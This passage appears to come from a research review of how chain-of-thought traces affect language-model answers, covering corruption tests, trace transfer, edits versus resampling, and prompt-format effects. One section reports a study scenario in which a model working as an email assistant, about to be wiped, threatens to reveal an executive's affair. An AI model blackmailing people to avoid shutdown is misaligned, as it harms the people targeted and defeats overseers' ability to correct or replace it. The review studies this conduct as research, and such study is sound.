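| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1 | – |

Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the effect of the ordinary ending almost disappeared at 32 billion parameters. Qwen 2.5-32B still answered 94% of the questions correctly, compared with 30% when it had no trace, so it was using the steps. But size isn't the only factor, because 14-billion-parameter models differ widely. The 32B result also comes from a single model tested on 100 questions with the ordinary ending.

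Garcia concludes that the results of corruption tests also stop depending on the trace format at 32B, but the evidence for this is weaker. Without the statement, corrupting any third of the trace lowered Qwen 2.5-32B's score by at most 2 points, and Qwen 2.5-3B's score also fell only slightly. Garcia reports no corruption results for the 32B model with the statement in place, so the two formats can't be compared at that size.

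Qwen3-8B's results are harder to explain. In thinking mode, it answered all 100 questions correctly whichever third Garcia corrupted, even with the statement present. Yet when only the statement was wrong, it gave that wrong answer about 65% of the time. Evidently, a model can be vulnerable to one kind of altered ending but not another.

### The replacement sentences had effects of their own

Garcia's first placeholder was "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Given this text, Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign before 94 of 100 answers, and its accuracy was 6%. Corrupting the last third of the trace raised accuracy to 16%, apparently by disrupting the placeholder.

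A more neutral sentence, "The calculation above gives the result," raised the model's accuracy to 27.3%, still far below the 60.6% it scored with the final answer statement. Corrupting the last third of the reasoning again improved accuracy, this time by 11.7 points. Garcia therefore focused on the 76 of 300 questions that the model had answered correctly in both formats. On these, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 97.4 points with the statement and 10.5 without it. This comparison removes the difference in starting accuracy, but it includes only questions the model could answer without the statement.

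Phi-3-mini had the opposite problem, scoring 34% when the trace ended with the correct answer and 90% when the neutral sentence replaced it. A formatting or extraction problem seems more likely than Garcia's explanation, which suggests that the stated answer sometimes overrode the reasoning. The stated answer was correct, so copying it would have raised the score.

In a further check on 500 questions, accuracy was 95% with the original traces and 75%, 61% and 70% with three neutral replacement sentences. The choice of replacement sentence therefore changed accuracy by up to 14 points, more than the 4-point fall in the main experiment.

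The tests with a deliberately wrong statement are more convincing because they need no placeholder. Some of the 7B models also put minus signs in front of their answers in these tests, and Garcia counted −260 as 260 in the main results. This correction raised Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy on fully correct traces from 65.5% to 99%, but accuracy was zero under either scoring rule when the trace ended with a wrong statement.

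### Garcia's three prerequisites

Garcia proposes that experimenters meet three conditions before they interpret a corruption test.

The first is a question-only control, in which the model must answer immediately, without a trace. If it scores about as well as it does with the trace, it didn't need the steps, so its resistance to corruption reveals nothing about them. Qwen 2.5-3B passed this check on GSM8K, scoring 6% without a trace and 97% with one. It did not clearly pass on 60 synthetic problems, where it scored 8.3% without a trace and 18.3% with one.

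Next, the experimenter should describe the format by recording where the trace states the answer. Checking only the last line can miss earlier statements of it. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), about 36% of traces stated the correct answer within their first fifth, even though the model that wrote them had not been shown the answer. Garcia recommends repeating the test without the answer if it usually appears in the same place.

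Finally, a sweep of all positions means corrupting the beginning, middle and end of the reasoning separately. Testing only the last third can miss the steps that most affect accuracy. In the synthetic problems, the early steps pick out the quantities in the question, and the last steps don't state the answer. Corrupting the first third cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80.0% to 3.3%, while corrupting the middle or the end left it at 70% or higher.

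Garcia presents this reversal as evidence that sensitivity to corruption depends on where the answer appears. But the early steps contain quantities, not the answer, so the reversal is better evidence that the model used those quantities. A corruption test can therefore detect useful steps when no final answer statement hides their effect.

Because of the problems with the placeholders, an experimenter who replaces the statement should try several replacement sentences and report the accuracy with each before corrupting anything else.

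### Giving one model's trace to another

A trace can also help a model that didn't write it. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such transfers to separate copying an answer from continuing the reasoning. Three stronger models wrote traces, and four weaker ones received them in growing portions, from the first tenth to the whole. With each portion, the receiving model either had to answer at once or could continue reasoning first.

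Weaker models almost matched stronger ones when given the stronger models' complete traces. On AIME, the average difference was 0.17 points, although the weaker models scored only 16–46% with their own reasoning and the stronger models scored 70–84%. The weaker models may have followed the reasoning or simply found the answer in the trace.

The growing portions help to distinguish these explanations. On AIME, when the receiver had to answer at once, 94.5% of its first correct answers came at or after the point where the correct answer appeared in the trace. When it could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before that point. The same partial trace was therefore of little use for an immediate answer but often enough for a model that could finish the work. (Both percentages cover only cases in which the trace's author was right and the receiver was right at least once.)

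Both figures are imperfect measures. Cheng and colleagues counted the answer as present as soon as the right number appeared anywhere in the trace, even if it was an unrelated intermediate value. This could make forced answers look more dependent on a stated answer than they were. Some of the 88.1% may also be problems the receiver could have solved alone.

A narrower analysis addresses the second problem by including only AIME cases in which the receiver failed without any of the trace, then succeeded with a partial trace that did not yet contain the answer. In 235 of these 494 cases, the partial trace mainly supplied an approach, such as a useful equation or a way to divide the problem. In 234, it mainly supplied intermediate results, and the other 25 were mixed or unclear. A language model assigned these labels, and people agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked, so the even split is approximate,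 but both approaches and intermediate results seem to help.

The pattern differed on the other two benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of first correct forced answers came before the trace stated the answer. The receivers already differed in accuracy without a trace, so many of these early correct answers probably came from their own knowledge and from guessing among the options.

In ZebraLogic puzzles, clues determine, for example, who lives in which house. The answer has many parts, and a trace may fill them in one at a time. On these puzzles, 40.1% of first correct forced answers came before the complete solution appeared, but the trace had given 82.8% of the parts on average by the time a receiver first succeeded. When the receiver could continue reasoning, it needed only 37.7%. Checking only for the complete answer would have missed most of this leakage.

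### Agreement without a stated answer

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) removed explicit answer statements from reasoning traces before passing them between models. They tested whether five models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters would reach the same answer when given the same trace. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate clinical values from patient notes, sharing traces raised agreement from 25% to as much as 66%.

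The models also agreed on wrong answers more often, so a trace can influence a model's answers without making them more accurate. GPT-OSS-20B scored 45% with an empty trace, but only 24% with traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 26% with traces from a 7-billion-parameter one. The steps influenced its answers even without a final answer statement. However, a final calculation can reveal the result as plainly as "The answer is 28", so some of the agreement could come from copying.

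A trace's usefulness to another model can also differ from its usefulness to the model that wrote it. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models portions of traces from 12 larger ones and let them continue reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its traces ranked 11th in how much they helped the small models. The rankings stayed broadly similar when Roytburg and colleagues excluded portions that contained the correct answer, with an average correlation of 0.84. A strong model may leave out steps that a weaker model needs, so a trace that doesn't help another model could still have been essential to the model that wrote it.

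### Reading a finished trace and writing a new one

Like the shuffling tests, Garcia's tests concern how a model reads a finished trace, so they don't show that writing the trace was useless. In the pen problem, once a model has used the 40 to work out 28 and has written "The answer is 28", corrupting the 40 may have no effect. Leaving that statement in place preserves the result of the step being tested, so the test measures only whether the step has any further influence on the answer.

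Garcia examined the writing stage by stopping models partway through their own GSM8K traces and forcing them to answer. In a separate test, models received increasingly long portions of known correct solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Steps available | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B, own trace | 1.5 | 2 | 14 | 27 | 24 | 56 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, own trace | 1.5 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 49 |
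| Correct solution supplied | 2 | 5 | 27 | 53 | 77 | 99 |

After one written step, the two Qwen models could give fewer than 5% of the answers they eventually got right. If they had settled on these answers before writing and then merely justified them, they should have been able to give them early. Stating the answer in the last line may contribute to the final rise, but it can't explain the earlier increases, because the models hadn't written that line yet. Most of the gain on these problems therefore seems to require several written steps, even though the same models may rely mainly on the last line when they read a completed trace.

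## Do outside edits and the model's own alternative steps give the same result?

An experimenter can test how a model writes a trace, and not only how it reads a finished one, by editing the trace partway through and letting the model write the rest. But the model can then undo the edit. Suppose it has written "5 × 8 = 40" in the pen problem, and the experimenter changes the 40 to 45. If the model then writes "Wait, 5 × 8 is 40", it will still reach 28, even though it needed the 40 to get there.

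In an outside edit, a person, a program or another model changes the reasoning trace. If the edit has little effect on the answer, the original step may still have been important, because the model may have repaired an inserted error or ignored the new text and recalculated from the question. The edit can also have effects unrelated to the step, such as changing the model's writing style. Alternatively, the experimenter can resample the step by having the same model write it again.

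### Seven edits at five points

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata measured how well models recover from outside edits. They tested nine open-weight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved. They cut each model's own trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length, made one of seven edits, and had the same model continue eight times. Six of the edits affected only the last step before the cut, and the seventh paraphrased the whole trace up to the cut.

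The table shows how often the continuations reached the correct answer in mathematics, in percent, averaged over the nine models.

| Edit | Cut at 10% | Cut at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | 96.0 | 98.5 |
| Paraphrase of the trace so far | 86.5 | 96.3 |
| Random characters inserted into the step | 93.0 | 96.7 |
| Unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | 90.7 | 92.3 |
| Wrong step | 95.3 | 98.1 |
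| False mathematical statement | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Opening of an unrelated line of reasoning | 86.2 | 93.5 |

A false mathematical statement did no more harm to scores than a correct step from another model. The traces show that the models made repairs, so these scores alone don't show that the truth of a step hardly matters. After a false claim about multiplying by 9, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the equation in the problem. It also stopped to check the correct step, then accepted it.

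The strongest models could recover from wrong steps repeatedly. On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps, letting the model write a paragraph of its own reasoning after each. QwQ-32B still answered 99.1% of the problems correctly after five wrong steps. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.4% after one wrong step to 45.6% after five.

Models also differ in which edits disturb them. EXAONE-Deep-32B scored 99.3% after an early wrong step but 48.7% after an early switch to an unrelated topic. The second score accounts for much of the low average in the last row. The Wikipedia paragraph disturbed QwQ-32B most. Testing only one kind of edit could therefore make either model look much more fragile or much more robust than the other.

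Outside edits are probably a weaker test now than in 2023 because newer models are more likely to notice and correct them. QwQ-32B found the first mistake in a multistep arithmetic solution 90.3% of the time, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4, even though GPT-4 was given worked examples.

### Why a paraphrase did more harm than a mistake

The early paraphrase lowered accuracy by about ten points compared with the correct step from another model. Lost content could explain some of this drop, since GPT-5.1 judged only 93% of a sample of mathematics paraphrases equivalent to the originals. But the paraphrase did the least harm at the 90% mark, where it covered the most text and so could have lost the most content. The paraphrase's effect on the reasoning that followed is a better explanation.

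Von Recum and colleagues think that paraphrasing removes expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". They had a language model label whether each of the 20 sentences after an edit questioned the earlier text. In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences did. Most edits raised that share for about five sentences, but after a paraphrase it was 7.6%, close to the 6.8% in the paraphrased text. The models had continued in the more confident style, and several also wrote much shorter traces.

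To test whether doubt helps, the researchers added "Wait" after each edit on the logic problems. They counted a problem as solved if at least five of the eight continuations were right. With cuts at 10%, adding "Wait" raised the share of problems solved by 20.5 percentage points after the unrelated reasoning, 3.0 after the paraphrase and 0.9 after the wrong step. Doubt can evidently help a model leave an irrelevant topic. There is weaker evidence that paraphrasing does harm because it removes doubt, though one word may be too little to restore the original style.

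A linear classifier applied to the models' internal states distinguished paraphrased traces from unedited ones with up to 99.6% accuracy. Paraphrasing therefore changes a model's internal state detectably even when the content stays nearly the same, so a paraphrased trace is a poor control for an unedited one.

### The effect of choosing solved problems

Using only solved problems ensures that the models were capable of solving them, but it also biases the recovery rates. A problem that a 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve is easy for a 32-billion-parameter one, which may be able to start again from the question. The larger model might not recover from losing a step on a problem at the limit of its ability, so high recovery rates on easy problems are weak evidence of how it would do on hard ones.

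The other bias makes the edits look more harmful than they are. Models sometimes solve a problem by luck and would fail on another attempt even without an edit. The closest thing to a control for this is inserting a correct step from another model. With the cut at 10%, the smallest model scored only 85.1% after a correct step, compared with 81.6% after a wrong one. Most of its failures after a wrong step may therefore have little to do with the step being wrong.

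A further test suggests that the recovery rate depends mainly on which model continues the trace. With cuts at 30%, QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when it continued edited traces from the smallest model. When the smallest model continued QwQ-32B's edited traces, it recovered on 67.1%, barely more than the 65.3% with its own. The recovery rate therefore measures the model's ability better than it measures the importance of the step.

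### How resampling works

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the importance of a sentence by comparing it with what the model might have written instead:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence.
2. Have the model write a new sentence there and finish the trace, 100 times.
3. Keep only the runs in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original.
4. Put the original sentence back and have the model finish the trace from there, 100 times.
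5. Compare the final answers from the two sets of runs.

The third step is necessary because the model often writes the same thing in other words, and the experimenter would then be comparing the sentence with a paraphrase of itself. To compare meanings, Bogdan and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers and gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings. They counted two sentences as different if their similarity was below the median for the dataset.

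Let S be the original sentence and T the new one. Let A be the final answer when the trace contains S, and A′ the final answer when it contains T. The counterfactual importance of S is

importance(S) = D[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

where ≉ means "differs in meaning from" and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D[ P ‖ Q ] = Σ P(a) × ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

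The sum runs over all possible answers a. In an invented example, the model answers 28 in 80% of runs with the original sentence and 30 in the other 20%. With different sentences, it gives each answer half the time. The importance is then

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.2) ≈ 0.22

The importance is zero if the two sets of answers have the same distribution. The measure has no sign, so a sentence can have a high value whether it helps the model or misleads it.

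### Plans against calculations

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. They chose ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, which left room for a sentence to raise or lower accuracy. For each problem they took one correct trace and one incorrect trace, averaging 144 sentences in length.

Sentences that set out a plan, expressed uncertainty or returned to an earlier point had higher counterfactual importance than those that recalled a fact or did a calculation. Forcing the model to answer after each sentence gave a different ranking, in which calculations mattered most.

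For example, one problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In its 13th sentence, the model proposed converting the number to decimal and then to binary. Resampling showed a sharp rise in expected accuracy at that sentence. Forced answers didn't show this rise, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

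The two rankings are compatible. Once the model has chosen the conversion, it will nearly always carry out the calculations, and if the experimenter removes a calculation, the model is likely to do it in the next sentence. Resampling therefore assigns more importance to the plan than to the calculations. A calculation can still be necessary despite its low counterfactual importance, which is consistent with the evidence that models need the intermediate values in a trace.

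The ranking comes from only 20 traces by one model. As a check, Bogdan and colleagues blocked later tokens from attending to a sentence and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. These changes correlated positively with the sentence-to-sentence effects from resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20.

### A direct comparison

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared outside edits to a model's reasoning with alternative sentences the model wrote when resampled. Its main scenarios involve decisions rather than problems with one right answer. In one, a model working as an office email assistant reads that an executive is about to have it wiped and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions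 of doubt or ethical concern.

The outside sentences came from the researchers, other models, and the same model's traces in other contexts. To get resampled sentences, the researchers had the model write many candidates at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning. The outside sentences mostly left the blackmail rate about the same, while the resampled ones changed it far more, with reductions of up to 100%. Results were similar in a second scenario, where the model could expose the executive's conduct to others.

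The difference was much smaller in the text right around the insertion. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model ignored the inserted sentence and the percentage in which it changed its plan. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | MATH: no effect | MATH: plan changed |
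|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| From another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones, but the change rarely lasted until the final decision. The model seems to have undone the edit later rather than ignored it. On MATH problems, the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest this is because a correction in mathematics depends less on its context. The large advantage of resampling in the decision scenarios may not carry over to accuracy on problems with a right answer.

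It is also unclear why resampled sentences had more effect on decisions than handwritten ones. Since only tokens carry over from one pass to the next, typing in the exact sentence the model would have sampled would lead to the same range of outcomes. The advantage must therefore lie in what the sentences say and how well they fit. One handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this," while a resampled one, "However, that's speculative," objected to the particular scheme the model had just proposed. The comparison doesn't show whether handwritten sentences had less effect because their style was foreign to the model or because they were less relevant. Macar and colleagues also tried an agent that composed sentences while seeing the model's probabilities. Its sentences still had less effect than resampled ones, so making a sentence more probable may not be enough.

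### When the model brings an idea back

One round of resampling can miss the importance of an idea that the model drops in one sentence and states again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled again wherever the idea returned, until it stayed out of the trace. They call the number of rounds the idea's resilience. They then calculated its importance using only runs in which it never came back:

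importance++(S) = D[ p(A′ | no later sentence resembles S) ‖ p(A) ]

Here "later" includes the sentence that replaced S. In the blackmail scenario, statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, so they had almost no effect on the decision. Planning statements were harder to remove and had a larger effect. The ordinary measure had shown little difference between these types of statement.

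Part of the planning result is nearly true by definition, since a trace that never contains a plan to blackmail someone will rarely end in blackmail. Runs in which an idea never returns may also differ in other ways, and the formula counts the effects of those differences as effects of the missing idea. The low score for self-preservation is more informative, and it fits a separate test in which inserting self-preservation statements had almost no effect, whether the researchers wrote them or resampled them.

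### Replacing a whole trace in a driving task

Some outside edits have a large effect. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a model that reads camera images and chooses directions for a car in an underground car park, and that had learned to write a trace before each decision. The researchers replaced every trace with the same one, which ended in a decision to turn right, and left the images unchanged. The model's F1 score, which accounts for both wrong and missed decisions, fell from 72.1% to 11.8%.

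To check whether the model had simply copied the words "turn right", Lin and colleagues took the trace the model had written for each image and swapped only the direction words, so that "turn left" became "turn right". The description of the scene still matched the image, but the score was only 16.8%. They infer that the model follows the conclusion of the reasoning and isn't merely matching words.

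The control shows only that the collapse doesn't require a foreign trace or a description of the wrong scene. The swap also reversed the stated decision, which is this task's version of a final answer statement, so a model that only copied the decision would have failed in the same way. In one altered trace, a left-turn sign leads to a decision to turn right. Removing the decision and reversing only the sign would better test whether the model uses the reasoning.

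The model also had no chance to repair the trace, because its decision came immediately afterwards, whereas models in the recovery tests by von Recum and colleagues could continue reasoning. This difference may explain much of the contrast between the collapse here and the near-complete recovery there, although the models and tasks also differ. In a second driving task, plotting a path, the fixed trace had much less effect, raising the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

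Despite their influence, the traces did not improve the driving model's performance. On the first task, it scored 73.5% when trained without them and 72.1% when trained with them.

### What each method estimates

The methods answer different questions, so their results can differ even when each is correct.

| Method | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Outside edit, then a forced answer | How much the answer depends on the text in front of the model |
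| Outside edit, then free continuation | The effect of that particular edit after any repair |
| Resampled step, then free continuation | The effect of the original step compared with the model's own likely alternatives |
| Resampling until an idea stays away | How answers differ in runs that never express the idea |

For explaining an ordinary trace, resampling is usually the better choice, because it compares the step with something that could really have happened. But it can test only alternatives that the model produces. If an alternative has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 draws is

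1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

In 100 samples, a step that the model writes one time in a hundred has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and a step that it writes one time in a thousand has a chance of under 10%. One appearance would still be too few to estimate the step's effect.

Resampling is also hard to use on steps that the model almost always writes. If 98 of 100 draws repeat "5 × 8 = 40" in some form, only two runs without it are left for comparison, and those may be unusual in other ways. More draws help, but the compute required rises quickly for long traces. Resampling therefore can't readily show what would happen if a capable model made a mistake it hardly ever makes, or if a search tool put a false claim into its trace. To test this, an experimenter has to write the error into the trace and let the model continue.

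## Does the gain hold across tasks and prompt formats?

Most of the experiments so far used mathematics problems, often in a single prompt format. A gain measured this way may not hold for medical questions, or even for the same problems in a different format.

### Mathematics and symbols

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 conference papers from 2024 and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers. The 1,218 comparisons in these papers showed an average gain of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, accuracy was 56.1% without reasoning and 56.8% with it.

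Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed a similar pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, while questions about common sense or reading comprehension showed little or no gain. On the 13 datasets that test knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning, 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset still showed a statistically significant gain, but 26 of them involved MMLU or MMLU-Pro, which include mathematics questions.

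On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. An equals sign is a rough marker of mathematics. A model that calculates will write one, so the split partly reflects how the model answered, not only what the question required.

Sprague and colleagues also tested why symbolic tasks benefit. They had models write a formal plan for each problem, such as a short Python program. The models then answered directly from the plan, worked through it step by step, or passed it to a separate program to run. For many models and datasets, the plan alone didn't account for most of the gain. Working through the steps helped more, and having a program run the plan usually helped most. This fits the evidence that models need written intermediate values, and it would explain why reasoning adds little on tasks with nothing to calculate.

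### Other people's beliefs

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on three sets of questions about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Most of its comparisons are between different models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, but Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each answered with thinking on and off. The table shows the gain from thinking for these two models, in percentage points.

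| Questions | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HiToM (beliefs about other people's beliefs) | −7.7 | +9.4 |
| ToMATO (conversations) | −5.7 | −1.8 |
| ToMBench (a wide range of mental states) | +5.5 | +2.1 |

The scores have no confidence intervals, so some of the smaller differences could be noise. Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning hurts performance on complex social questions, based partly on their finding that wrong answers on HiToM tended to follow long reasoning traces.

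Truncation could explain much of this. Output was capped at 2,048 tokens wherever possible, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM peaked at lengths of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly 2,048 tokens of English. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1% to 70.6% when its thinking was stopped at 1,500 tokens and it was made to answer. With thinking off, it had scored 55.8%.

### Characters, medicine and images

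In one test from *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B judge whether each of 800 strings was a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same backwards. With no worked examples in the prompt, thinking raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. With four examples, it lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6%, a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. This drop is unexpected because tasks about individual characters are symbolic, so one would expect reasoning to help.

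In the four-example test, the model missed 91 of the 400 real palindromes with thinking on and 37 with it off. Every reply could be parsed, so parsing failures don't explain the extra misses. But turning thinking on also changed the chat template and raised the output limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, so the reasoning trace wasn't the only difference.

Reasoning also appeared to hurt performance on medical questions. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Asking the model to think step by step lowered its accuracy from 47.6% to 41.9%. Reasoning corrected 512 answers but made 750 correct answers wrong, which implies a 95% interval of about −7.3 to −4.0 points for the change in accuracy.

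That interval covers sampling error but not scoring error, which may be serious here. The scoring program took the first valid option letter in each reply, so it would record A for a trace that goes through the options in order. The recorded answer was A in all three failed traces that the study prints with their options. In one of them, the 256-token output limit cut the model off while it was still discussing the options. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, and perhaps even whether it was a loss.

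Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) tested different prompts on five families of vision-language models before comparing such models with children aged 5 to 12 in *LEVANTE-bench*. The six tasks included mathematics, vocabulary and mentally rotating shapes. Step-by-step prompts often lowered accuracy substantially in models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. They also made more replies unreadable to the scoring program, which could account for some of the lost accuracy.

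*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared thinking and ordinary versions of small models on text and images. It measured how often a model reached the right answer despite at least one flaw in its reasoning.

| Benchmark | Thinking version, % | Ordinary version, % |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles | 23.0 | 8.4 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9 | 47.5 |
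| MMMU (specialist knowledge with images) | 32.9 | 33.8 |
| MATH-500 | 40.8 | 17.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 11.1 | 24.5 |

The thinking versions recovered more often on three benchmarks, but much less often on the logic questions. The results don't split simply between symbolic and other tasks. Developers trained the two versions separately, so these differences can't be attributed to the reasoning trace alone.

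### Ceilings and floors

A missing gain may only mean that a task is too easy. A model can't gain more than the share of questions it gets wrong without reasoning:

largest possible gain = 100 − A(direct, f)

Qwen3.6-27B reached this limit when it counted the characters in 400 strings after four worked examples. It made eight mistakes with thinking off and none with thinking on. The gain was 2.0 points, the most possible from a score of 98.0%.

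An experimenter can allow for the ceiling by reporting

share of errors removed = gain / (100 − A(direct, f))

This share is 2.0 / 2.0 = 1 for counting characters and 3.6 / 8.1 ≈ 0.44 for palindromes with no worked examples. It helps in comparing easy tasks with hard ones, but it is unreliable when it depends on as few as eight mistakes, or when some answers are counted as mistakes only because the answer key is wrong.

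A ceiling doesn't always explain why thinking adds little to a model's score. With four worked examples, Gemma4-31B scored about 99% on finding a letter in a string whether thinking was on or off, so it had almost no room to improve. But it had plenty of room when calculating how many edits would turn one string into another, and it scored 39.5% with thinking on and 37.5% with it off. On three other tasks, its scores in the two modes matched to the first decimal place. The model may have written little or nothing in its thinking block, but only checking the traces could show whether it did.

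Scores near zero can also hide a gain. Gemma4-31B scored 0.5% both with and without written reasoning when it had to copy the text between two character positions in a long document. The reasoning could have brought its answers much closer to the right text without producing more exact matches.

Sprague and colleagues found that written reasoning helped mainly on mathematics and symbolic tasks. On the other tasks in the published papers, accuracy without reasoning averaged 56.1%, which left room for a gain of up to 44 points. Some individual datasets may have been too easy to show a gain, but high starting accuracy doesn't explain the overall pattern.

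### Accuracy varies with the format

Prompt format could affect accuracy, the gain from reasoning or the cause of that gain, and each possibility needs its own evidence. The effect on accuracy is well established. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) reports that Sclar and colleagues showed in 2024 that open models can be highly sensitive to formatting changes that preserve a prompt's meaning. Sclar and colleagues also argued that results from a single format can misrepresent a model.

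Layout can have a very large effect on accuracy. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small models on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. On the benchmarks for classifying news by topic and film reviews by sentiment, moving the instruction away from the text lowered every model's accuracy, by 6.1 to 47.1 points, and all ten 95% intervals excluded zero. On two benchmarks of science and general reasoning questions, the same change shifted accuracy by −6.3 to +4.3 points. The templates also differed in wording, so position may not account for the whole effect.

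Noise in the prompt can be even more damaging. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) inserted, deleted or changed tokens in the test questions. With 30% noise, the step-by-step accuracy of Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to nearly zero. But that much noise may have damaged the problems as well as their format.

Option order matters when a model favours certain positions. Manik and Wang found that the correct answer was option A in all 500 questions they had prepared from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A model that favoured A would have looked truthful. After they shuffled the options, a model that always answered A would have scored 23.8%.

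Sadanandan and Behzadan report that MedGemma-4B's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 27.3% when they shuffled the answer options, and to 20.2% when they moved each option along by one place. These figures are hard to believe because, in another of their tests, the same model averaged 45.1% over four option orders, with a standard deviation of only 1.7 points. A similar drop would occur if the answer key wasn't updated to match the options' new positions.

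Requiring a format with named fields, such as JSON, can make answers easier to extract, but some models can't produce it. Tan and colleagues found that a short prompt asking for JSON performed well in the worst cases across models and tasks, but they had to let the smallest models reply with a single letter instead. Field order also matters for an experiment on reasoning. Their format listed "answer" before "reason", so a model that fills in the fields in order answers directly, unless it has already reasoned in a thinking block.

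None of these results shows that the gain from reasoning varies. If a new layout lowers accuracy by 20 points both with and without reasoning, the gain stays the same.

### The gain can change sign

To measure how much the gain changes between formats f₁ and f₂, an experimenter needs four accuracies:

change in gain = [A(reasoning, f₂) − A(direct, f₂)] − [A(reasoning, f₁) − A(direct, f₁)]

Experiments often leave out a condition needed to measure how worked examples change the gain from written reasoning. Manik and Wang tested seven models on four benchmarks with an ordinary prompt, a step-by-step prompt, and a step-by-step prompt with worked examples. The ranking of the models depended on the prompt. But no condition combined worked examples with direct answers, so we can't tell from the results how the examples changed the gain. On TruthfulQA, even the step-by-step prompts included an instruction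 to output only the answer, so the models may not have written a reasoning trace.

Three of the studies of specific tasks report all four accuracies for a single model. The table gives accuracy in percent and gains in percentage points.

| Model and task | Format | Direct | Reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, medical exams | No worked examples | 47.6 | 41.9 | −5.7 |
| | Three worked examples | 35.7 | 40.8 | +5.1 |
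| Qwen3.6-27B, palindromes | No worked examples | 91.9 | 95.5 | +3.6 |
| | One worked example | 89.9 | 81.9 | −8.0 |
| | Four worked examples | 95.2 | 88.6 | −6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, HiToM | With answer options | 55.8 | 48.1 | −7.7 |
| | Without answer options | 51.0 | 62.9 | +11.9 |

In every case the gain changes sign, and worked examples push it in opposite directions for the first two models.

For MedGemma-4B, reasoning lowered accuracy without worked examples but raised it with them, mainly because the examples made direct answers less accurate. With the examples, the model chose option A for 76.0% of the questions when it answered directly, although A was correct for only 32.2%. Its direct score of 35.7% was only slightly better than it would have got by always answering A. When the model reasoned first, the examples lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points.

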